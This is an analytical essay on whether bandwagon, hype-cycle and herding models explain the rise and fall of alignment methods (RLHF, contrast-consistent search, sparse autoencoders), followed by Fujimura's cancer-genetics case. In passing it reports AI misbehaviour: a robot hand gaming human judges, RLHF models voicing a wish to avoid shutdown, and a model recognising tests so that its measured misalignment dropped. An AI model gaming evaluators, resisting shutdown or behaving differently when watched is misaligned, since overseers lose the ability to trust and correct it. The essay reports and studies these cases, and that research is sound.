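# Bandwagons, hype cycles and herding: how well do models of research fashion explain the adoption of alignment methods?

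## What do "bandwagon", "hype cycle" and "herding" mean when the subject is research?

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system behave as the people who build and use it intend, and how to check whether it does. Some alignment methods change a system, for instance by training a chatbot to decline requests for help with a crime. Others only inspect it, for instance by looking inside the chatbot for signs that it represents its own statement as false. Several alignment methods became popular quickly, and researchers later judged them less useful than they had hoped.

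Sociologists, economists and technology analysts had already described swings of this kind in other fields as "bandwagons", "herding" and "hype cycles". People use these words almost interchangeably in casual talk, but in the literature they refer to different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Three alignment methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. Suppose someone asks a language model to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers, and a hired reader picks the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the remaining work into two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores an answer to a given request. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that a reader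 prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is about 73 per cent. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward, to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the model's answers can come to score higher without being any better.

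Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a method for finding what a language model represents as true without changing the model, trusting what it writes or asking people to label statements true or false. It uses the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. CCS takes this activity for pairs of opposed statements, such as "Is Paris the capital of France? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The researcher subtracts the average for all the Yes items from each Yes item, does the same for the No items, and then trains a small classifier to give each statement a probability. The training penalty is (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)², where p is the probability given to the Yes statement and q the probability given to the No statement. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up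 to about one, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term penalises answering 0.5 to everything. The penalty is 0.05 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, compared with 0.25 when both are 0.5. The final probability of "yes" for each question is the average of p and 1 − q, which is 0.85 in the first case. A probe is a similar simple classifier, but researchers train it on internal activity with labels to detect one property. CCS has no labels and its formula doesn't refer to truth, so any other property that flips between the two halves of a pair would satisfy it equally well.

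A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works on internal activity, but has a broader aim. Many single neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the SAE as a small network that addresses this problem. It takes in the list of numbers for one token (a word or part of a word), rewrites it as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds the original from the nonzero entries. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁, where z is the original list, ẑ the rebuilt one and h the long sparse one. The first term penalises inaccurate copies, the second penalises heavy use of the long list, and the researcher sets α to balance the two.

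Each entry in the long list is a "feature", and researchers often name it after the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. Anthropic reported that one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Given the model's activity on a sentence about the bridge, the SAE outputs a short list of active features that includes this one. But the names can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reader's notes, points out that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

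### Shannon's editorial

Complaints about fashion in research are much older than alignment methods. In a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon*, Claude Shannon (1956) objected to the popularity of his own subject. He had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels, eight years earlier. *TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, describes how the theory became popular. In December 1953 the magazine *Fortune* told its readers that peace and security might depend more on applications of the theory than on demonstrations of Einstein's famous equation. Shannon had read a draft and asked for a more modest opening. Researchers elsewhere adopted the vocabulary, one of them to analyse birdsong, and mentioning "information theory" often made it easier to get a grant. In 1955 the chairman of the engineers' professional group for the subject asked in its newsletter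 whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

Shannon replied that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He attributed this to its novelty and its links with fashionable fields such as computing and automation. He warned that the subject's "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words did not solve all their problems.

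He advised people in other fields to learn the theory's mathematics and its use in communication before borrowing it, and then to test each application by experiment. He wrote that if a human being sometimes acts like an ideal decoder, that is an experimental fact, and researchers must check it under many conditions. He advised colleagues to do more research and less exposition, criticise their own papers harder and publish fewer of them. He still expected the theory to keep growing in importance and thought some of the borrowed applications promising. *TMI* says the editorial, along with others that agreed with it, had the intended effect, but it relies on colleagues' recollections and gives no count of papers before and after.

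### Commitment, expectation and cause

Shannon used "bandwagon" to cover publicity, inflated hopes, and scientists taking up information theory. Later authors gave each its own term.

Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), a sociological study of one such episode, defines a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which many people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach to a problem. These resources are limited, and include grant money, posts, equipment and years of a student's training. The definition does not specify why people commit them. Fujimura also claimed that by 1984 cancer researchers were joining mainly because the bandwagon existed. She based this claim on interviews and observation, and funding totals could not have supported it.

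In a hype cycle, expectations rise to a peak, collapse, partly recover and level off. The consultancy Gartner introduced the idea in 1995 and divides the cycle into five phases, from "innovation trigger" to "plateau of productivity". Gartner's own summary confuses the definition by calling the chart a picture of "maturity and adoption", which are different from expectations. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016), an academic review, describes the stages as the peak, disappointment and recovery of expectations.

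Herding is one cause of people making the same decision. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she makes an investment she would not have made on her own because she learns that others are investing, or drops one she had planned because others have stayed out. She may think the others know something, her contract may reward imitation, or she may like to conform. In "spurious herding", by contrast, people who face similar problems with similar information reach the same decision separately, as investors might when they all sell shares after interest rates jump. The two are commonly confused. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) noted that empirical studies of herding had looked for clusters of trades and called the clusters they found herds.

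The same test applies to research. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, lists academics who choose a "hot" topic among his everyday examples of going along with others. A doctoral student who starts a project on SAEs is herding if she would have chosen differently after reading the same results without knowing how many other people were working on the topic. A harder case is the student who joins because the people already working on the topic have written good free software. Banerjee treats this kind of benefit, where an activity becomes more worthwhile because others do related things, as a separate explanation of clustering. That seems right for research too, because the student would have made the same choice if a single programmer had written the software.

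*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), notes that "herding" has several meanings even within the economics of social learning. The survey defines a herd as a pattern in which everyone acts alike from some point on, which can happen even when all the evidence is public and everyone has correctly followed it. It uses "information cascade" for a situation in which a person does best to ignore her own private information when choosing. The causal sense of herding, choosing something because others chose it and beyond what one's own evidence supports, is the one that matters for explaining a fashion.

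Bandwagons, hype cycles and herding need not occur together. Fifty laboratories that each run a careful trial and adopt the same method form a bandwagon without herding. Three laboratories that copy a fourth are herding, but are too few for a bandwagon. Journalists and funders can put a method through a whole hype cycle while only two small teams work on it. Shannon's editorial bears on all three terms. It reports that scientists had committed to his theory, though without figures, and forecasts a collapse of expectations with no recovery. Its evidence on herding is mixed, because it says these scientists were "attracted by the fanfare and by the new avenues opened to scientific analysis". Being attracted by fanfare suggests herding, while new avenues would be a reason to adopt the theory whatever others did.

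### Attention, expectation and use

Attention is how much people discuss a method, expectation is how much they hope for from it, and use is how much they apply it. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) draw part of this distinction when they compare the hype cycle with the older S-curve, which tracks the share of people who have adopted a product. When the two curves are combined in the standard way, most of the hype comes before the first adoptions. Shi and Herniman also complain that users of the hype cycle sometimes measure expectation and sometimes visibility, and that empirical studies have relied on patents, media coverage and search activity. These mainly measure attention rather than expectation, since news stories may be hopeful or hostile.

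The three can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory publishes "shadow testing", a method meant to catch models that behave well only when they detect a test.

| Year | Attention: papers that mention it | Expectation: researchers' average estimate of the chance that it will catch a deceptive model within five years | Use: developers who run it before releasing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30% | 0 |
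| 2 | 200 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 320 | 15% | 6 |
| 4 | 90 | 20% | 14 |

In year 3 a rival team shows that shadow testing misses most deliberate deception. Expectation drops by three quarters. This public lowering of hopes after bad results is called a correction. Attention goes up because critics and defenders are writing about the failure. Use also goes up, because developers have found that the test is cheap and catches ordinary bugs. A year later the argument is over and few people mention the method, but more developers run it than ever. A count of papers would date the peak to year 3, a survey of researchers would date it to year 2, and the developers' records would show no peak.

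Of the three, a bandwagon is the most closely related to a method's use, but one can also occur without the other. A laboratory may assign ten people to improve a method that no developer applies, so money and staff should be counted separately from use.

### Two hard cases

A method can be popular because it is good, and RLHF may be an example. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* credits it with significant gains in the helpfulness, truthfulness and controllability of language models. If many developers commit staff and money to such a method, there is a bandwagon by Fujimura's definition, which implies no criticism. A hype cycle requires expectations to exceed results and then fall. Herding can occur even when the method is good, since people can make a good choice by copying others. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)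 calls published results in the area noisy and hard to reproduce across settings. In those conditions, a developer's own trial is weak evidence and a competitor's decision looks more informative, so even a useful method may spread partly through imitation.

A method can also lose users because something better has arrived. RLHF developers have often used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the reinforcement learning step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches PPO and then several newer alternatives, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on human choices and needs no separate reward model. If a laboratory switches from PPO to DPO to save effort, its use of PPO falls to zero even though nobody was disappointed with it. A graph of PPO's use would show a rise and a fall, which could be mistaken for a correction of inflated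 expectations. When a method is replaced, however, use of its successor should rise as its own use falls, and estimates of what the old method can do should hold steady. After a correction, those estimates drop whether or not there is an alternative.

In the same example, whether the laboratory abandoned a method or stayed with one depends on how broadly the method is defined, because the textbook treats DPO as part of a chapter on RLHF. Anyone who claims that a method rose or fell in popularity first has to define what counts as that method.

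### What a model has to predict

Shi and Herniman's main complaint is that academic work on the hype cycle has mostly confirmed that hype occurs, without explaining much about why it rises and falls. A curve is easy to fit to past events, so a model that does more than describe them must specify in advance what will be measured and rule out some outcome that could easily happen. A prediction that expectations will rise and later fall rules out very little if the fall could come after six months or twenty years. A prediction that researchers' average estimate will halve within two years of its peak and then partly recover rules out much more, including a steady climb into routine use and a permanent collapse.

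Fujimura's definition of a bandwagon yields predictions only when combined with a mechanism that explains why approaches spread. If they spread because they come with ready-made tools, then when two methods are equally promising, more laboratories should adopt the one with better tools, and they should do so soon after the tools appear.

Researchers may make similar choices because they are herding or because they share the same evidence, so similar choices alone don't show herding. If researchers could not see what others had chosen, their choices should scatter under herding but stay clustered under shared evidence. The cascade models that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues survey also predict that a small piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because the people in it are close to indifferent between their options. People who each hold strong evidence of their own should barely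 react to such news. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that anyone can fully separate the two explanations with market data. This may be easier in research, because scientists give their reasons in grant proposals and can be asked about them in interviews.

If we study only methods that became popular and then disappointed, every model of rise and fall will fit them. A fair test also needs methods that stayed popular, and promising methods that never became popular.

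## What happened to three alignment methods after they became popular?

RLHF, CCS and SAEs all met serious criticism after they became popular. Developers then used RLHF even more widely, while researchers have largely dropped CCS. SAEs have lost their central place in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, though some researchers still use them for narrower jobs.

### RLHF: criticism without decline

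Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the modern form of RLHF in June 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the system learned to produce the behavior they preferred. OpenAI, where Christiano worked, reported that about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. It also reported that a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the human judges.

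For almost five years the method had few users. In March 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model they had trained to follow instructions, partly with RLHF. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used a very similar recipe for ChatGPT that November, and its competitors soon did the same.

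Researchers soon reported problems with RLHF. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that more RLHF made some behaviour worse, with models expressing stronger political views and a greater wish to avoid being shut down. In July 2023 *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, separated problems that better engineering might solve from problems with the approach itself. For example, people can't reliably judge answers to very hard questions, and one reward model can't represent a society whose members disagree. Casper and colleagues recommended using RLHF as one safeguard among several, rather than abandoning it. In the same month Meta released Llama 2, a chatbot model that it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons.

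It is unclear whether hopes for RLHF fell. Its inventors were cautious early on, though some people may have expected it to solve alignment. Christiano wrote in January 2023 that he expected simple versions of the approach to run into difficulties and had worked on RLHF as a basic step towards harder problems. OpenAI similarly warned in July 2023 that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

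RLHF is still a standard part of training chatbots, and textbooks from 2025 and 2026 teach it as one. But AI models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the answer. Laboratories don't publish how much of their training still depends on human choices. If only human comparisons count as RLHF, its share of training may have shrunk even while the total grew.

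### CCS: twelve months from launch to refutation

Burns and colleagues published CCS in December 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They tested it on six models and ten sets of questions. On average it was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. Safety researchers hoped that a method like this would eventually work when no human could check the answer.

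In June 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that simple changes to the test statements made both CCS and a probe fail. Six months later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more damaging result in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a proof that the CCS penalty can't single out truth.

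A classifier could give the Yes statement a probability of 1 and the No statement 0 whenever the text ends with the word "banana", and do the opposite whenever it doesn't. Both terms of the penalty would then be zero, so the classifier would get a perfect score without learning anything about truth. Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs in practice. When they added one of two random words to the end of each text, CCS tended to learn which word was there, and when they added a fictional character's opinion, it tended to learn the opinion.

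Interest in CCS faded after that. Later researchers have mostly mentioned it as a baseline or a warning. No developer appears to have run it on a model before release, so it had little practical use even before interest faded.

### SAEs: from two papers to Golden Gate Claude

Two teams introduced SAEs for language models within weeks of each other. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic released *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. Both teams worked on small models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal language, at a time when interpreting single neurons looked hopeless. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the Anthropic team rated how interpretable neurons were on a scale with a maximum of 14, and the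 median neuron scored 0.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic showed that SAEs also worked on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Two days later, the company opened Golden Gate Claude to the public for 24 hours. This was the same model with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up far beyond the normal range, and it brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. The demonstration made it obvious that the feature affected the model's behavior. It showed less clearly whether SAEs were better than other ways of steering a model, because Anthropic had not set it up as a comparison.

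OpenAI applied SAEs to GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a large free collection of them for its Gemma models that summer. Researchers also rapidly invented new versions, most of which aimed for a better trade-off between reconstructing the model's activations accurately and keeping few features active.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of informal posts, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq gave an early warning about the accuracy of the copies. He wrote that when an SAE's copy replaces the original activity at one layer of a language model, the model usually gets much worse at predicting the next word. He estimated that it performs like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the compute. He thought many people had missed this because most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, where a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to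 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first rise is far worse, because reducing error by the same amount takes much more compute when a model is already good. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true to him, though hard to convert into exact compute figures. He added that nobody knew how to evaluate the quality of an SAE.

In January 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues also gave a warning about SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and an automatic scoring system rated the resulting features about as understandable as those from trained models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare results of this kind to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people.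 The researchers found "activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran. Probes and several other interpretability methods have the same weakness as SAEs. The interpretability researcher agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, thinks the random-weights result reflects poor automatic scoring more than a problem with SAEs.

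### Google DeepMind's test

Researchers cannot check the features an SAE finds against the true features of a language model, because nobody has a list of them. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described an attempt to get around this. They argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already be able to do something useful that can be measured without reference to interpretability.

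The team chose the task of detecting harmful requests. A classifier had to use the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a medium-sized chatbot model, to determine whether the user was asking for something harmful, even when the user had added a jailbreak. A jailbreak is text meant to get around the model's safety training. The team trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as those that asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters rather than carry it out.

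The team compared two kinds of classifier, an ordinary linear probe that could use all the numbers in the model's activity and an SAE probe that could use only one or a few features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because a few meaningful features should capture the idea of harm, while a probe with thousands of numbers to choose from might pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

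Instead, the linear probe generalised better than the SAE probes. The team scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new prompts of the same type, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. In case the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data, the team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

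They also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals. The probe's score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or by 0.039 with the SAEs that had extra chat training. This suggests that the reconstructions leave out some of the information a classifier needs to recognise harm in new forms.

SAEs did help the team find a misleading clue in the training data. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks, and the team found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

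A more basic limit of the test is that the linear probe scored over 0.999, so an SAE could at best tie with it. The result shows that detecting harmful requests doesn't require an SAE when labelled examples are available. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody has labels or knows what to look for.

Smith and colleagues based their decision on more than this experiment, whose results they called "disheartening" but not a sufficient reason to change direction. Other teams had published similarly disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on many datasets. The SAE probes rarely did better, and when they did, it was mainly on data with many wrong labels. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,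 the team wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

These studies were not fully independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan took part in both the DeepMind project and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. A team at Anthropic, however, had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting requests for help with misusing biology. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that another type of probe could generally match this kind of advantage.

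The DeepMind team announced that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority. It said that SAEs were not useless, that others should keep working on them, and that it might return to them. But it no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field had put too much effort into them. According to agarriga, opinion seemed to turn against SAEs with this announcement. Some researchers had already left, including a group led by Lee Sharkey, which had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and started decomposing models' weights instead of their activations.

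### The "pragmatic" turn

Nanda's doubts soon went beyond SAEs. In September 2025 the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, they would start from a safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

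They used their own SAE research as an example of what had gone wrong. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and had judged their progress by how accurately an SAE could copy a model's activations while using few features. In hindsight, they did not know what those numbers meant. A perfect copy would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a somewhat better one would make possible. They felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could do what they had hoped, and far more from trying SAEs on tasks like detecting harmful requests.

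A later case gave similar evidence. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. The model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda and colleagues note that SAEs did not beat this simple technique, though many researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for this purpose. They still considered SAEs a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for, but they objected to how much effort the field was putting into them.

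### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues directly tested the standard measures of SAE quality. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of about 20 features. They then trained four popular types of SAE on this data and checked how many of the known features each one found.

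When all the features were equally common, three of the four types found almost none. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200, even though its copies explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in real models, TopK found 43 per cent and the other three found between 7 and 9 per cent, though all four explained about 71 per cent of the variation. A good copy is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. TopK's success shows that an SAE can find them, at least in easy conditions.

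Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built handicapped SAEs to compare with ordinary ones. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature. One handicapped version kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values during training, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting values. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, ordinary SAEs should easily outscore all of these versions.

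They trained the SAEs on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens of web text each. The headline scores were close:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in the model's activity that the copy explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How understandable the features are, by automatic scoring | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
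| How precisely researchers can edit the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The handicapped SAEs still learned a good deal, so these figures are easy to overread. The clearest case is the soft-frozen version, which matched ordinary SAEs on automatic scoring. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. Such a direction can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it. In the Gemma model, which has 2,304 dimensions, training can choose u almost freely, so a feature that is "close to random" in this sense can still point a good part of the way towards something meaningful.

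Despite this objection, Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion still holds that the standard tests can't confirm that an SAE has found a model's real features. This weakens the earlier positive results on SAEs more than the negative ones, because many of the positive results were high scores on tests like these. The DeepMind team's negative result doesn't depend on such tests, because it came from a practical task with a known right answer.

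### Where SAEs stood in late 2026

Researchers had adopted SAEs because they believed that models pack many unrelated concepts into each neuron. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish that belief, argued that it was mostly wrong. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of the neurons had one main job. Only 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises the essay and lists among its findings that SAEs had mostly found copies of existing neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper published in November, makes a similar case.

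If Cammarata is right, SAEs addressed a problem that hardly existed, at least in modern models. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. DeepMind's team, which had criticized SAEs earlier, had become less hopeful about understanding whole networks, but Cammarata became more hopeful and thought that researchers could skip the SAE.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic, the company most closely associated with SAEs, announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, and that over the past year it had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. SAEs had been the team's best-known tool for the older aim, but much of Lindsey's reasoning concerns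 new needs rather than past failures. Models had begun to do more of their thinking without writing it down, and several had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating. Anthropic also had newer tools by then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had used one to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

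Anthropic's change is therefore weaker evidence of disappointment with SAEs than DeepMind's. Teams seem to have left SAEs partly because the method failed, partly because a better one arrived and partly because the teams' problems changed.

### Dates and quantities

The next table gives the main dates, with the number of months since launch in brackets.

| Method | Launch | Breakthrough to wide popularity | First serious negative result | Public reassessment |
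|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | March 2022 (57) | December 2022 (66) | July 2023 (73) |
| CCS | December 2022 | No separate event | June 2023 (6) | December 2023 (12) |
| SAEs | September 2023 | May 2024 (8) | January 2025 (16) | March 2025 (18) |

Someone else could date the first negative result for RLHF or SAEs earlier, since OpenAI described the deceptive robot hand in 2017 and Bushnaq criticised SAEs in 2024. The choice of starting point affects the intervals even more. RLHF took six years to go from launch to reassessment, but only 16 months from breakthrough to reassessment. SAEs took 10 months from breakthrough to reassessment.

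Dates are much easier to find than numbers. Reviews of safety research appear every year, but there seems to be no consistent yearly count of papers or projects for any of the three methods. The closest figure is for all of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that includes SAEs. Wiblin wrote in 2025 that it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but he does not say how many of them worked on SAEs. Nobody regularly surveyed researchers about their hopes for these methods either, so the only evidence of expectations is what prominent people wrote.

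RLHF's use clearly grew. There is weaker evidence that hopes for it fell at the same time, because its developers had described it as incomplete before the main catalogue of its limits appeared. CCS lost attention and credibility, but it was almost never used outside research.

For SAEs, the fall in expectations is well documented. Researchers who had spent a year on them said publicly that they had hoped for too much, and agarriga met people who said flatly that SAEs don't work, which he considers an overcorrection. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, went further in a comment on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), writing that mechanistic interpretability as a whole had probably been bad for AI safety because of what its researchers could have done instead. There is also evidence of a move to narrower uses. DeepMind recommends SAEs for exploration in both of its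 statements, and for debugging datasets in the earlier one. But this evidence shows only what researchers recommend, and nobody has published figures on how many still train or run SAEs.

| Method | Attention | Expectation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Low until 2022, then very high; no yearly count | Mixed from early on; critics set out its limits in 2023 | Rose sharply from 2022; still standard in late 2026, alongside AI feedback and automatic checking |
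| CCS | Rose in 2023 and faded after December 2023; no yearly count | High among some safety researchers, then low after the proof | Research only; no known use before a model's release |
| SAEs | Rose from late 2023, especially in 2024; later papers were often critical; no yearly count | Very high in 2024; much lower from March 2025, with some defenders | Broad research use in 2024; later recommended mainly for exploring models and debugging datasets; no count of users |

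## How did cancer genetics become a bandwagon, and did sparse autoencoders spread the same way?

The history of SAEs shows when researchers adopted them, but not why so many did so within about a year. Fujimura asked the same question about cancer research in the United States, where, in roughly a decade, a large part of the field turned to studying cancer as a disease of DNA. She argued that molecular biologists had made their approach unusually easy for others to adopt.

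She gathered evidence until 1986. She interviewed scientists, technicians, students, administrators at research institutes and funding bodies, and managers at a biotechnology company. She also watched people work in university and company laboratories, took courses on tumour biology, and read journals, laboratory manuals and suppliers' catalogues. The catalogues mattered because she treated science as a kind of work, in which what a laboratory can study depends on what it can buy, whom it can hire and how soon it has to publish.

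Her study centres on the theory that cancer begins when certain normal genes change into cancer-causing ones, called oncogenes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, added an oncogene category to its database in 1983. That year it listed 54 projects worth $5.5 million. In 1987 it listed 648 projects worth $103.2 million, nearly nineteen times as much money. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since applicants have a reason to use a word that funders like. But NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987, and that category describes what laboratories physically did.

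### Routine tools and a unifying theory

Fujimura divides the story into seven stages. The first is the state of the field before the 1970s, when endocrinologists, immunologists, geneticists and others studied cancer in cells and whole animals, for instance by transplanting tumours between inbred mice. They had no way to test ideas about cancer at the molecular level.

The second stage was the invention of recombinant DNA techniques, which cut, join and copy DNA. In 1973 biologists first joined DNA from a simple organism without a cell nucleus to DNA from an organism whose cells have nuclei, as human cells do. By 1977 they could also copy individual genes in bacteria and read the genes' sequences fairly quickly, but only specialists could use these techniques reliably.

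In the third stage the techniques became routine. Separating pieces of DNA by length had required a centrifuge and the manual skill biologists called "golden hands", until suppliers sold equipment and written procedures for a simpler method. Companies sold enzymes by post, and the first automatic machine for making short pieces of DNA went on sale in 1981. In 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published a manual of step-by-step recipes. The biologist Walter Gilbert described giving a sequencing task to a student with no sequencing experience, who worked out about 1,000 units of DNA in seven months and the rest of the molecule in the next six.

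The oncogene theory came fourth. Virologists had found genes in normal cells that could turn the cells cancerous. Molecular biologists, including Robert Weinberg, had separately found genes in human tumours that had a similar effect when transferred into other cells. In 1983 Weinberg and his colleagues announced that the two groups had found the same class of genes. Supporters of the theory also claimed that chemicals, radiation, hormones and viruses might all cause cancer through these genes. A researcher who had spent years on radiation could therefore treat the study of oncogenes as the next step in the same project.

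In the fifth stage, the theory's supporters offered the theory and the techniques together, as what Fujimura calls a standardized package. Newcomers used the techniques to manipulate genes, and the theory to choose which gene to study and interpret the result. This gave them a supply of "doable problems", research questions that they had the skills, money, tools and time to answer and that an audience wanted answered. In a 1983 review, the virologist J. Michael Bishop suggested oncogene questions to people in fields as distant as evolutionary biology and epidemiology. One laboratory received so many requests for its DNA samples that a technician worked full time making and sending them, until the laboratory passed the job to a non-profit supplier.

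The cancer genetics bandwagon grew partly through promotion. One of Fujimura's interviewees described a talk on oncogenes at a cell biology conference and said most of the audience was awed and couldn't judge the difficulties in the data.

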